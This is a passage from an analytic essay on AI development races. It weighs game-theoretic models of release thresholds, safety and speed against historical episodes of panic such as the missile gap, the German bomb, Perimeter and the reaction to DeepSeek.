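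If the officials found a rival's victory quite tolerable (v = 0.9), the threshold would be 14 percent. If they kept v at 0.5 but saw only a 10 percent chance of the rival moving first, the threshold would be 6 percent. If q is zero, the threshold is also zero, and the government can let the testers finish.

The value of q depends on what the rival expects, and the rival is doing the same calculation. If each side expects the other to move, q is close to 1, and the threshold in the first example reaches 60 percent. Suppose both governments have systems with a 30 percent chance of disaster, and both put v at 0.5. If each sees only a 10 percent chance that the other will go first, the threshold is 6.5 percent and both wait. If each is certain that the other will go first, the threshold is 65 percent and both release. In both cases the technology is the same and the governments' expectations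 turn out to be about right.

The problem is worse if the two systems are equally dangerous and the rival is certain to release its own. The government then faces the same chance of disaster whether it releases or waits, so if it prefers winning to losing at all, it will release at any level of danger short of certain disaster. The "suicide region" in the Lowy Institute's essay follows this logic.

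Someone in another country who didn't care which side won would set v at 1, and would want the government to release only if p were below q times r. In the first example, that limit is 10 percent rather than 30. If the real danger were 20 percent, the government would be exposing everyone else to a risk that a neutral person would refuse.

### What the threshold leaves out

The model assumes that waiting makes the system safe, but testing cannot guarantee that. If the system still had a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster after six more months of tests, the threshold in the first example would rise from 30 to 35 percent. A government has less reason to wait if the tests remove less of the risk.

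It also assumes that releasing first ends the contest. The rival might release its own dangerous system anyway, perhaps more hastily. If it did so half the time whatever the government chose, the threshold would fall from 30 to about 22 percent. The rival might also start a war. Rendall and colleagues point out that states may be quick to attack if they think the balance of power is about to shift against them, and a release could easily look like such a shift. Any chance that the release would cause a war is a further reason to wait.

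A real government has more than two options. It could run the most important tests in a month, give the system to a few hundred users, or call the rival and ask. Each might be better than either releasing now or waiting six months.

The value of v also depends on how bad the disaster is. If a disaster would kill everyone, living under a foreign power looks much closer to winning than to losing everything, so v should be high. But even at v = 0.99, with q = 0.5 and r = 0.2, the threshold is still about 10 percent, because the rival could also cause the disaster.

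### Panic, arrogance and greed as errors

Each of the three motives causes a mistake in one part of the model. Panic makes a government overestimate q or r, so its rival looks closer or more reckless than it is. Arrogance makes it underestimate p. Greed makes it assign a lower v, because the more it wants the prize beyond what security requires, the worse coming second looks.

Each of the four governments in the table has a system with a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster (r = 0.2).

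| Government | Threshold without the error | Error | What it compares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panicked | 6% | Puts q at 0.5 when it is 0.1 | 20% danger, 30% threshold |
| Arrogant | 14% | Puts p at 10% when it is 20% | 10% danger, 14% threshold |
| Greedy | 14% | Puts v at 0.5 when security alone would justify 0.9 | 20% danger, 30% threshold |
| Calm | 30% | None | 20% danger, 30% threshold |

All four governments release their AI. The first three would have waited if they had used the right numbers, so in their cases the motive explains the decision. The calm government made no mistake. An outsider who saw only the release couldn't tell which of the four cases it was.

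The match isn't perfect. Panic can also make officials stop looking for alternatives, which no term in the model captures. Arrogance about a lead has the opposite effect to arrogance about control, because a government that overrates its lead will understate q and so wait longer than it should.

Greed is also harder to identify than the other two. Officials can check q against intelligence and p against test results, but v depends partly on what they want. Suppose that, for security reasons alone, a country's leaders value a disaster at 0, coming second at 9 and winning at 10, so v is 0.9. If they also want the glory and profits of winning, and value those at 8, winning is worth 18 and v falls to 0.5.

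A low v may instead reflect a justified fear of domination. If the rival had a record of invading its neighbors or jailing its critics, a government could put v near zero without being greedy. Others argue that victory would be worth much less than leaders think, which would raise v.

### Choosing how careful to be

In the threshold model, the government cannot change p. In practice, developers can lower it by working more carefully, but that takes time. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) contains the best-known model of this choice between care and speed.

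In the model, n teams compete to build the first advanced AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ. Each then picks a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

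A team gets 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster. If another team's AI works, the first team gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. In the terms used above, v is 1 − e. The maximum μ measures how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. When μ is large, the teams usually differ so much in skill that a team gains little by dropping precautions.

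Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium at three levels of information. In a Nash equilibrium, no team would want to change its own choice given what the others are doing.

Suppose first that nobody knows any team's capability, not even their own. All teams choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth se to it, since it gets s instead of s(1 − e). But its AI is now slightly more likely to fail in the cases it would have won anyway, which costs it ε/n. It stops cutting when the gain equals the cost:

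se/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en)

The teams take full precautions if the importance of skill (μ) is at least the level of enmity (e) multiplied by the number of teams (n). Below that threshold, they take fewer precautions when there are more teams, when enmity is higher and when skill matters less.

When each team knows only its own capability, weaker teams take more risks than strong ones. A team with capability x chooses a safety level s = x/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1, where n is the number of teams and e is the level of enmity between them.

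When everyone knows everything, the leader's choice of safety level, s, depends on its lead over the second team, Δ. The second team could overtake by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. It has no reason to do so if winning at that level is worth no more to it than letting the leader win, that is, if s − Δ ≤ (1 − e)s. The highest safety level the leader can choose without being overtaken is therefore s = Δ/e, again capped at 1. If the second team is right behind, the leader takes almost no precautions.

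These are the probabilities of disaster that the formulas give for a few cases:

| Case | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5, μ = 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 teams, e = 1, μ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5, μ = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In the first case, halving the enmity cuts the danger almost in half, if the teams have any information. Going from two teams to five raises the danger a lot. Surprisingly, more information usually increases the danger. If teams know only their own capability, a reckless winner has to be a weak team, and a weak team wins only if all the others are weaker still. If they know every team's capability, even a very strong leader can become reckless when another team is close behind.

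The last row is an exception. When enmity and μ are both low, it is safer for teams to know everything than to know only their own capability. The effect of extra teams can also reverse. If teams know only their own capability and μ is large, adding teams makes a weak winner less likely.

In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers knew almost nothing, because they knew what resources they had but not how hard AI was to build. That is much less true now that companies compare test scores within hours of every release.

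### Whether a small lead decides the race

The team with the best score always wins in that model, which is a strong assumption for research. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck. If k₁ and k₂ are the scores of two states, the first wins with probability

exp(mk₁) / [exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂)]

The parameter m is the decisiveness of the race. A state whose score is 0.1 higher than its rival's wins 52 percent of the time if m is 1, 65 percent if m is 6 and more than 99 percent if m is 50. As m grows without limit, the model approaches the earlier one, in which luck plays no part.

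More decisive races, where small leads matter more and luck matters less, are usually more dangerous because cutting corners is more likely to pay off. Learning about a rival's capabilities can lead two states to compete less if they find they are far apart, or to drop their precautions if they find they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that the first effect is stronger unless the race is highly decisive, so the finding that openness is dangerous holds only when small leads decide the race. In the example they plot, with enmity at 0.9 and μ at 1.44, letting both states know everything is safer than keeping capabilities secret when m, the measure of decisiveness, is below 6, and more dangerous when it is above 6.

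The paper illustrates decisiveness with the early work on the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, so nobody could tell how much working slightly faster would help. American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing key results. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, and the United States was soon spending heavily. AI developers can predict fairly well how much extra computing power will improve a model, which suggests that decisiveness is now fairly high for AI, though no one has estimated it.

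The paper's other historical cases are weaker evidence. Sputnik was public and the United States was close behind, so a race followed, whereas South Africa built its bombs in secret and set off no race. The model fits both cases. But the paper uses one case for each combination of a small or large gap between rivals and public or private information, and four cases chosen that way can't really test the model.

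Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider what happens if the loser can cause a disaster with its own tests. Both sides then take fewer precautions, because each gets only part of the benefit of its own care.

### Desperate laggards

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) found in *Safety Not Guaranteed* that a race between two sides is sometimes, but not always, most dangerous when they are nearly level.

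In the model, two states learn about a technology in three steps. At the last step, they understand it completely and can use it safely. Before that, a state can release the most powerful version it can build, release a weaker version that it understands better, or wait and learn more. A disaster lowers each state's payoff by 1, and losing the race lowers the loser's payoff by e, which is less than 1.

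They compare the states to runners near the end of a race. Runners who are level have little reason to cheat because they have a decent chance of winning fairly, and a runner who is hopelessly far behind gives up. The dangerous runner is behind but close enough to win by cutting across the grass. When enmity is high and the trailing state has a good chance of winning even with its cruder technology, it gambles. The leader may then take more risks too, to finish before the trailing state causes a disaster. In this case, the danger falls if the trailing state catches up. When enmity is moderate or the trailing state is weak, that state waits, and the danger rises if it catches up.

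*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports somewhat similar behaviour in a laboratory race, where people took more risks after falling behind, although the experiment was not designed to test for this effect. China fits the description of a capable laggard better than Russia does. If enmity between Washington and Beijing is high, widening the American lead could make China more reckless before it led China to give up.

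Stafford and colleagues also found that safety research can backfire. In one of their examples, with enmity at 0.3, neither state releases anything while one state is behind if the most powerful version has more than about a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster. If the chance is below about 17 percent, both states always release the most powerful version they have. Research that cut the danger from 21 to 16 percent would therefore make a disaster more likely overall. Once the technology is safe enough that both states would release it, further safety improvements reduce the danger.

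These results are fairly robust. They still hold with more than two states, without a perfectly safe top step, and when a disaster hurts only the state that caused it. The calculations always assume that the states settle on the least dangerous equilibrium available, so real states might do worse. Lower enmity never increases the danger in this model or in the one by Armstrong and colleagues.

*The IAEA Solution* presents a related model in which the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such a deal can sometimes hold without outside enforcement.

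### Races in which rivals can respond

In most of the models above, each side chooses its precautions once, but real developers can watch each other and change their minds. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two companies can adjust their speed at every moment, from 0 (a halt) to 1 (as fast as possible). Safety research advances at a steady speed, g, which is less than 1. If the better of the two companies' systems gets ahead of safety research, there is a constant threat of a disaster that would wipe out both companies' profits.

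A company's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at the smaller rate β. The outcome depends on how the rate of disaster compares with two cutoffs:

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), the companies can't sustain a safe pace, because racing together pays both of them more than holding back together.
- Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, they may either race or hold to the safe pace.
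- Above (1 − g)α, racing forever stops being an equilibrium, because a company gains by slowing down even against a rival that always races.

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the cutoffs are disaster rates of 0.5 and 1. Between them, both companies would prefer that both keep to the safe pace, but neither can bring that about alone. In one example, a company with a small lead slows down for a while against a rival that always races, and ends up with about 1.5 percent less than if it had raced from the start. This small loss is enough to make slowing down a mistake. Similarly, in the threshold model, two governments with the same technology may both wait or both release, depending on what they expect of each other.

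Greater danger encourages caution in this model, as it sometimes does in Stafford and colleagues' model. The worst case may be a technology that could cause a catastrophe but isn't dangerous enough to make the people racing to build it cautious.

Fudenberg and Koh reach nearly the opposite conclusion from Armstrong and colleagues about the effect of knowing a rival's progress. They consider a company that can hide its progress until it puts a system into use. The longer it can hide, the bigger the lead it can build before its rival notices, which makes a safe pace harder to sustain. If teams choose only once, knowing that a rival is close only gives them a reason to hurry, but if they can respond to each other, that knowledge also lets each punish the other for racing. Secrecy between Washington and Beijing therefore looks much more harmful if the two governments can react to each other in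 time.

Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China, but the companies in their model care only about profit. A government that also cared about its citizens' lives would find it easier to hold back, though it might find it harder if it saw a rival's victory as a very bad outcome.

### Putting numbers on a race

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much of the danger comes from competition. Gan starts from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which AI goes from automating machine learning engineering to beating human scientists in every field in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. In the model, safety research accumulates over time, and a year of it cuts the danger at every later stage by almost two thirds, so slower development leaves more time for that research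 to reduce the danger.

Three companies race for a commercial prize. Each gets the whole benefit of its own speed but counts only a third of the danger that its speed adds. The results are:

| What the companies do | Time taken | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| All three race | 18 months | 75% |
| They compete, but arriving early doesn't help to win the prize | 55 months | 12% |
| One rule sets the speed that is best for all three | 69 months | 6% |

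If only one company slowed to the speed the common rule would set, the danger would fall only to 57 percent, because the others would keep going fast. By this reasoning, the White House accord of September 2026 won't slow the race, since it doesn't limit speed. Better safety research helps less than expected, because the companies respond by speeding up. In the cases Gan calculates, this cancels between 26 and 34 percent of the gain. That is a milder version of the backfiring Stafford and colleagues found. The companies in Gan's model adjust their speed gradually, whereas the states in the other model jump from holding back to releasing.

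The 75 percent is an assumption, so these figures are not forecasts. If racing carried a 25 percent chance of catastrophe instead, a common rule would cut it to about 4 percent. Competition would still account for most of the risk, but there would be much less risk to remove.

Gan finds that the risk rises with the number of companies in the race, from 53 percent with two to 81 percent with four. Gan assumes that each new company brings its own computing power. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026), Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn reach a similar conclusion. As Gan summarizes it, they hold the industry's total resources fixed and find that splitting them among more companies shifts them toward speed. Fudenberg and Koh note that companies in that paper make their decisions once and for all, so it can't capture rivals reacting to each other. Gan's result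 also depends partly on how new companies affect the danger. If each one adds a fixed amount, individual companies may slow down as their number grows beyond three, though the total danger still rises in the cases Gan works out.

A second paper, *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), applies the scenario to two countries, one six months behind the other. If both race, the chance of catastrophe is 80 percent. If both pause for a year while continuing safety research, it falls to 27 percent. If only the leader pauses for a year, it falls to 29 percent. This is far below the 57 percent for a single company, but the country that pauses starts with a lead and still finishes first.

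Gan assumes here that the danger ends for everyone once the first country finishes, perhaps because its AI can protect the world from the other country's. Under this assumption, a joint pause of two years cuts the danger to 7 percent. If the second country's program stays dangerous until it finishes too, the figure is 79 percent.

The two countries would have trouble agreeing to pause even when both would gain. In Gan's example, each country gets 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. If one secretly races while the other pauses, the racing country gets 3.2 and the other gets 0.6. Each does better by racing whatever the other does, so without monitoring both race. A 32 percent chance of catching a country that cheats in time would be enough to change that. But chips keep accumulating during a pause, so a cheating country needs less and less time to catch up, and in the example monitoring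 is no longer worth its cost after about 19 months. Gan made up these payoffs, and no evidence supports the particular values.

Gan also shows why the government in the opening case may have more time than it thinks. A rival progresses partly through its own research and partly by copying the leader, and copying slows down as there is less left to copy. A leader that stops will therefore stay ahead for longer than its lead suggests. If four fifths of the rival's progress comes from copying, a rival four months behind would take about eight months to catch up, which would give the testers their six months. If only half comes from copying, it would take about five and a half months, which is slightly too short. Both figures assume that the rival's own research runs at a constant speed, and they would probably be shorter if AI were speeding it up. The officials should therefore ask their intelligence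 service how far behind the rival is and how it has been keeping up.

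## Panic: fear of falling behind

Suppose the officials in the opening case learn that their rival has mostly been copying them and is unlikely to release first. If they then let the testers finish, they were afraid but not panicking. Panic shows in how officials treat evidence and alternatives, much more than in how anxious they feel. A government whose spies have read the rival's test results may be terrified with good reason, because its high estimate of q, the probability that the rival goes first, is accurate.

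Officials can rush a release without being afraid. For example, a minister might cut the tests short to have something to announce at a summit. A calm committee can also panic, in the sense used here, if its procedures always assume the worst. To tell these cases apart afterwards, a historian can check whether officials lowered their estimate of the rival when reassuring information arrived, and whether they seriously considered any option between releasing and waiting.

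### How fear gets ahead of the evidence

Governments usually blame intelligence officers more for missing a threat than for exaggerating one. Officers therefore tend to report the most a rival could do, and politicians easily read that as what the rival will do. When a search for the threat finds nothing, someone points out that the rival may have hidden it.

That is true, but a search that finds nothing should still make a secret program seem less likely. Suppose officials see a 50 percent chance that a rival has a secret program, and any such program would certainly release first. They run a search that would find such a program 70 percent of the time, and it finds nothing. Their estimate should fall to 23 percent, and after a second, independent search with the same result, to 8 percent. With the values used in the first example of the threshold model, the highest danger at which the government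 would release drops from 30 percent to 14 and then to 5, but it would stay at 30 if officials gave the searches no weight.

Robert Jervis described some of the psychology behind this fear in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976). Leaders fit new information to what they already believe. They also tend to see a rival as more united and deliberate than it is, so they may mistake one faction's project for a national plan. Jervis didn't consider leaders foolish for relying on prior beliefs, since nobody can interpret evidence without them. Churchill was no more open to contrary evidence than Chamberlain, but he was right about Hitler. A leader's resistance to contrary evidence is therefore only weak evidence that the leader's fear is mistaken.

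Fear also grows when leaders believe their chance to act is running out. In the spring of 1914 Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the German general staff, told the foreign minister that Russia would finish rearming in two or three years and that Germany should fight before then. Russia was rearming, so the fear had a basis. But the argument that Germany had to act immediately because it would be less safe later was weak, since it left out everything else Germany might have done with the time.

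Such windows sometimes turn out not to exist. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008) describes an American scare of the 1970s. The United States had about 2,200 warheads on its land-based long-range missiles, and the Soviet Union was adding about 500 a year to its own. The United States was still ahead in strategic warheads overall, but Americans worried about the category in which they were losing ground. Some intelligence projections put the Soviet total in that category as high as 14,000 by the mid-1980s, but the Soviets ended up with somewhat more than 6,000.

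Lack of time can do the most damage. In *Decision Making* (1977), the psychologists Irving Janis and Leon Mann described a state they called hypervigilance, which arises when people see serious danger in every option, think a better one may exist and believe they have no time to find it. They then seize on whatever promises quick relief. Janis had argued in *Victims of Groupthink* (1972) that close-knit groups of advisers also suppress their doubts to preserve agreement, as Kennedy's did before the failed Bay of Pigs landing in Cuba in 1961.

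The Cuban missile crisis a year later went better, partly because Kennedy had time. On the first day, most of his advisers leaned toward an air strike on the Soviet missiles in Cuba. The White House kept the discovery secret for six days, and by then the group favored a naval blockade instead. The government in the opening case has months, which should help even more unless someone convinces it that it has only days.

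In *Between Peace and War* (1981), the political scientist Richard Ned Lebow studied 26 crises. He argued that leaders who felt too weak to back down, at home or abroad, often convinced themselves that their opponent would back down instead, and ignored advisers who warned otherwise. If he is right, officials who overestimate q may also underestimate p, the danger of their own system, because they can't bear to wait and so want to believe that the testers are exaggerating.

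Other scholars have criticized this research heavily. Christopher Achen and Duncan Snidal objected in 1989 that these case studies draw mostly on crises, in which deterrence has already failed or nearly failed. The same habits of mind might be just as common in cases that never became crises, which these studies mostly leave out. In 1998, Roderick Kramer reexamined the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam decisions using newly available records, and concluded that Kennedy and Johnson had been making political calculations more than yielding to group pressure.

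The one attempt at a count came in 1987, when Gregory Herek, Janis and Paul Huth rated how American governments had handled 19 crises and found that faulty procedures were associated with worse outcomes. David Welch replied that they had overrated the handling of the Cuban missile crisis, and they accused Welch of errors in turn. Raters who know how a crisis ended may also find more faults in the ones that ended badly. The research gives good reasons to expect panic in some crises, but it doesn't show how often panic decides the outcome.

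### The German bomb

The Manhattan Project began from the fear, reasonable at the time, that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. German chemists had discovered nuclear fission in 1938, and the scientists who joined the project knew that Germany still had first-rate physicists. According to Makhijani, their one overarching reason for taking part was the need to build a bomb before Germany did.

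Wellerstein (2015), in *When did the Allies know there wasn't a German bomb?*, traces how the fear rose and fell. It peaked in mid-1942, just as the Americans moved from research to production. That June the physicist Arthur Compton, who ran the project's Chicago laboratory, warned that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, they "should be dropping fission bombs on us in 1943". Compton had no access to intelligence on Germany. The memo assumed that German scientists understood as much as American ones, and they did. But they had judged a bomb too large and uncertain an effort for a country at war, and at about the time Compton was writing, Germany decided not to give it priority. Compton was right about what the rival knew and wrong about what it would choose. (The memo also argued for speeding up Compton's own program.)

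It took until the end of 1943 for British intelligence to conclude that Germany's bomb project was making no real progress. It had a spy at a German scientific publisher, it could follow the movements of the leading physicist, Werner Heisenberg, and it saw no factories on the scale that a bomb would need. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, agreed in January 1944 that a German atomic weapon was unlikely. But he would not dismiss the possibility until someone had explained away every report to the contrary.

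Groves's rule comes close to panic as defined here, because almost no evidence could satisfy it. But the rule has some merit. If a Nazi victory would be as bad as a disaster, then the value of coming second, v, is zero and the risk threshold equals q. Even a 5 percent chance of a German bomb would then justify accepting up to a 5 percent chance of disaster. Wellerstein also finds the uncertainty convenient for Groves, since the possibility of a German bomb could justify nearly anything.

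Others changed their minds sooner. In February 1944 the secretary of war, Henry Stimson, told members of Congress that "we are probably in a race with the enemy", but by June he was describing the race in the past tense. In late November Samuel Goudsmit, the chief scientist of a mission that followed the Allied armies into Europe, concluded from captured papers, laboratories and interviews that Germany had no bomb and wouldn't have one soon. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at Los Alamos, then asked to leave, and Wellerstein knows of nobody else there who did. The work went on, and in August 1945, three months after Germany's surrender, the United States dropped two bombs on Japan, which had no serious bomb program.

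Fear of a rival's bomb therefore explains why the project started, but not why the United States used its own. *Are you really in a race?*, an essay on mistaken races, suggests that the scientists' fear brought nuclear weapons forward by perhaps a decade. This guess is plausible because spending on the project, which peaked at 0.4 percent of American GDP, would have been hard to defend in peacetime. Similarly, one set of officials could build an advanced AI out of fear, and another could release it later for different reasons.

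### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced a successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which can carry a nuclear warhead to another continent. It launched the first Sputnik satellite in October. American intelligence agencies quickly produced a special estimate, in which they suspected that the Soviet missile program was already on a "crash" basis, according to the CIA (1975). Many Americans came to believe that the Soviets would soon have far more ICBMs than the United States.

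The table shows how the estimates for 1961 shrank. The first two come from the CIA's *History of the "Missile Gap"* (1970), which is mainly a review by the intelligence officer Howard Stoertz. The others come from two September 1961 documents that the State Department has published, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) and a memorandum.

| Date of estimate | Soviet ICBMs or launchers | Period it refers to |
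|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | 500 possible | Mid-1960 to mid-1961 |
| February 1960 | 140–200 | Mid-1961 |
| June 1961 | 50–100 | Mid-1961 |
| September 1961 | 10–25 | September 1961 |
| September 1961, Air Force dissent | About 50 | Mid-1961 |

The true number of Soviet missiles was four, according to Day in *Of myths and missiles*. Daniel Ellsberg, then an analyst at the RAND Corporation, later put the American force at about forty, so the United States was ahead by ten to one when it thought it was behind. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* points out that the United States never had fewer ICBMs in place than the Soviet Union during the supposed gap. In early 1960 the CIA expected 36 Soviet missiles by the end of the year, but the Soviets deployed only two.

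The estimators knew they had little evidence. They could judge the missile itself quite well from Soviet test flights, but they couldn't see factories or most of the places where the missiles might be based. In a draft briefing from February 1961, Sherman Kent, who headed the CIA's estimates board, wrote that they would have preferred to give no numbers. They gave them because the missile was the one threat that the United States couldn't answer, and fear of it made it harder for them to admit what they didn't know.

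Stoertz's review also shows the other two habits. The estimators decided that a lack of firm evidence of deployment didn't mean there was no deployment. They also thought there would be a window in mid-1961 when Soviet missiles could threaten American bomber bases that the United States had not yet protected.

The Air Force, however, regularly argued for higher estimates of Soviet ICBMs, and the Army for lower ones. In April 1960 a working group under an Army major reported that the Soviets had only one operational ICBM site, their test range. That contradicted the official estimate, and the agencies set up a permanent group to study the question in response. The official numbers came down sharply only in September 1961, after new intelligence, including satellite photographs, had covered more than half of the areas most likely to contain ICBM sites.

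Only some of this was panic. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, boasted of turning out missiles "like sausages", and Soviet secrecy made the boast hard to check. Bird and Bird, in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, call the estimates reasonable but erroneous. Public alarm went far beyond the evidence, but most of the estimators made an honest mistake and corrected it when they had better information.

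The United States reacted to the Soviet successes by starting or speeding up about a dozen strategic weapons programs at once, according to Bird and Bird. But President Eisenhower, who doubted that the gap existed, refused much of what a panel of alarmed advisers wanted, including a vast program of fallout shelters. As with the atomic bomb, the buildup continued after the fear had passed. Kennedy's defense secretary, Robert McNamara, knew by the autumn of 1961 that the United States was ahead, but still went on to build 1,000 of the new Minuteman missiles.

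The missile race also shows why haste should be distinguished from panic. From the mid-1950s, the Air Force built its missiles and their bases before it had finished testing the designs, to save time. It chose this method well before Sputnik, so the missile gap can't be the reason.

The Harvard International Review's *A Race to Extinction* compared American fears of Chinese AI in 2023 with the missile gap, and put Chinese language models one to three years behind at the time. The comparison works better for secret systems than for public ones. Anyone can download a Chinese model with published weights and test it the same day, whereas the CIA had no such access to Soviet missiles. An error as large as the one in 1957 would probably have to be about systems China kept secret.

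### A race in the laboratory

Historical cases can't show what people would have done with a different rival or a different level of danger. Fernández Domingos and Han varied the danger in an online experiment. They paired people and told each player that they ran a company in a technology race. In every round, each player chose Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each one. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

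Unsafe also earned more points in each round. A player who chose it against a Safe opponent got 2.4 points and the opponent got 0.6. If both chose Unsafe they got 2 each, and if both chose Safe they got 1 each. But the winner, and only the winner, could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the winner's share of Unsafe moves multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. A winner in the 60 percent group who had chosen Unsafe half the time would face a 30 percent chance of losing everything.

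Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions in advance, that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and that a player's general taste for gambling, measured beforehand, would predict Unsafe moves. Neither prediction held. Players chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time in both the 60 and 90 percent groups, and 64 percent of the time in a 10 percent group that the researchers added later. The results cover 2,888 decisions that 338 participants made from the second round on.

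In an exploratory analysis, the best predictor of an Unsafe move was an Unsafe move by the opponent in the previous round, which roughly doubled the odds. In the type of analysis the researchers had registered in advance, this result fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance.

The effect of falling behind, which gives the paper its title, is weaker still. In one version of the analysis, when both players had just chosen Safe, each step of lead cut the odds of an Unsafe move by about a quarter. That result was barely significant, and it was no longer significant when the researchers left out the player's first-round move. But among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, those ahead were estimated to be slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again.

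Even the effect of the opponent's move need not come from panic. In a nine-round race against someone who always chooses Unsafe, a player who always chooses Safe earns about 5 points. Matching the opponent earns 61 on average when the maximum risk is 10 percent and 27 when it is 60 percent, so a perfectly calm player would copy the opponent at either risk level.

At 90 percent, matching earns only 7 points. The player would do better to choose Safe once, lose the race and keep the 17 points from the separate rounds, because losers bear no risk. States can't avoid the risk by losing, because a loss of control would endanger the losers too. Because the risk in the experiment was private, it can't show whether a shared danger would make people more careful than these players were, or less careful because each would bear only part of the harm they caused.

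The players also decided alone, with only a few pounds at stake. They could see their opponent's position and past moves on the screen, so they didn't have to guess the other side's strength, as a government might when estimating a rival's missiles. The experiment suggests that people readily respond to a reckless opponent by being reckless themselves, but it can't show how governments behave when they only suspect a rival of recklessness.

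### Whether the weaker side gambles

Psychology gives some reason to think that the losing side will take more risks. In a 1979 experiment, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between losing 3,000 Israeli pounds for certain and an 80 percent chance of losing 4,000. The gamble was worse on average, but 92 percent took it. When the same sums were gains, 80 percent preferred the certain 3,000. A government that sees second place as a loss might gamble in the same way, although individuals' answers about hypothetical money are weak evidence of how a cabinet would decide.

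Stafford and colleagues' model makes a similar prediction without assuming anything about psychology, but only for a laggard that still has a good chance of winning. When the Soviet Union was behind in long-range missiles, it first waited and later gambled. In about 1958, while Americans feared a crash program, Soviet leaders decided to deploy only a few of their first, cumbersome ICBMs and to bluff while they waited for a better design. In October 1961 the American government revealed that it knew the Soviets were behind. The next year Khrushchev secretly sent medium-range missiles, of which the Soviets had plenty, to Cuba, where they could reach the United States. Khrushchev also wanted to protect Cuba from invasion, so historians disagree about how much the missile balance mattered, but sending the missiles was certainly a gamble.

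Perimeter, a Soviet system nicknamed "dead hand" that went into service in 1985, is the closest precedent for a frightened state handing decisions to a machine. Soviet leaders feared that American missiles in West Germany and on submarines could kill them within minutes, before they could order retaliation. Rendall and colleagues cite the system as a precedent for automating launch decisions, and suggest that such automation might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground.

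Most of what outsiders know about Perimeter comes from the American analyst Bruce Blair, who revealed it in 1993, and from Valery Yarynich, a Soviet colonel who had worked on it. The high command would switch the system on in a crisis. Sensors then monitored for the light, shaking and radiation of nuclear explosions, and the system checked whether it could still reach the general staff. If it detected explosions and could not reach the general staff, authority passed to a few officers in a deep bunker. They could launch rockets that would fly across the country and radio firing orders to the nuclear missiles.

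In this account, people still made the final decision. In *The Dead Hand* (2009), the journalist David Hoffman reports that the Soviets also considered a fully automatic version and rejected it. But former Soviet officials interviewed in the early 1990s gave conflicting accounts, and some described a system closer to full automation. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that Perimeter was still in service. Nobody outside Russia can be sure how much of it is automatic now.

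Yarynich defended Perimeter as a protection against panic. A leader who knows that retaliation will happen anyway doesn't have to fire at the first radar warning, which may be false. This is a good argument against the idea that automation is always reckless. But the system also created a new way for a nuclear war to start by mistake, and the Soviets kept it secret, so it couldn't deter anyone. It is also a poor example of how a weaker state behaves, since by 1985 the Soviet Union had more land-based missile warheads than the United States, and its leaders feared losing the time to decide.

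### After DeepSeek

The alarm over DeepSeek is the best recent test of whether panic about AI changes what governments do. The company released its R1 model on 20 January 2025. A week later, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day, and President Trump called the model a wake-up call for American industry.

The American decisions that look most like a panicked response came too early to be one. Trump revoked Biden's main order on AI safety on 20 January, the day of the release. On 23 January, before the alarm had spread, he signed an order on removing barriers to American AI leadership. Both decisions followed from campaign promises.

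Governments responded to the alarm mainly with restrictions. Italy's data protection authority blocked the DeepSeek app within days, and Taiwan and Australia barred it from government devices. American officials began discussing tighter controls on the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for sale to China. In April the administration required a license to export it, and in July it reversed course. DeepSeek probably contributed to the license requirement, but the administration took over two months to impose it and dropped it after three, which doesn't look much like panic.

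In February, several Chinese city governments, including Shenzhen's, quickly built DeepSeek's model into their office systems. That counts as release inside government, and it clearly followed from DeepSeek's success. But the officials acted out of enthusiasm and pride rather than fear, and perhaps also a wish to please Beijing, which had begun to celebrate the company.

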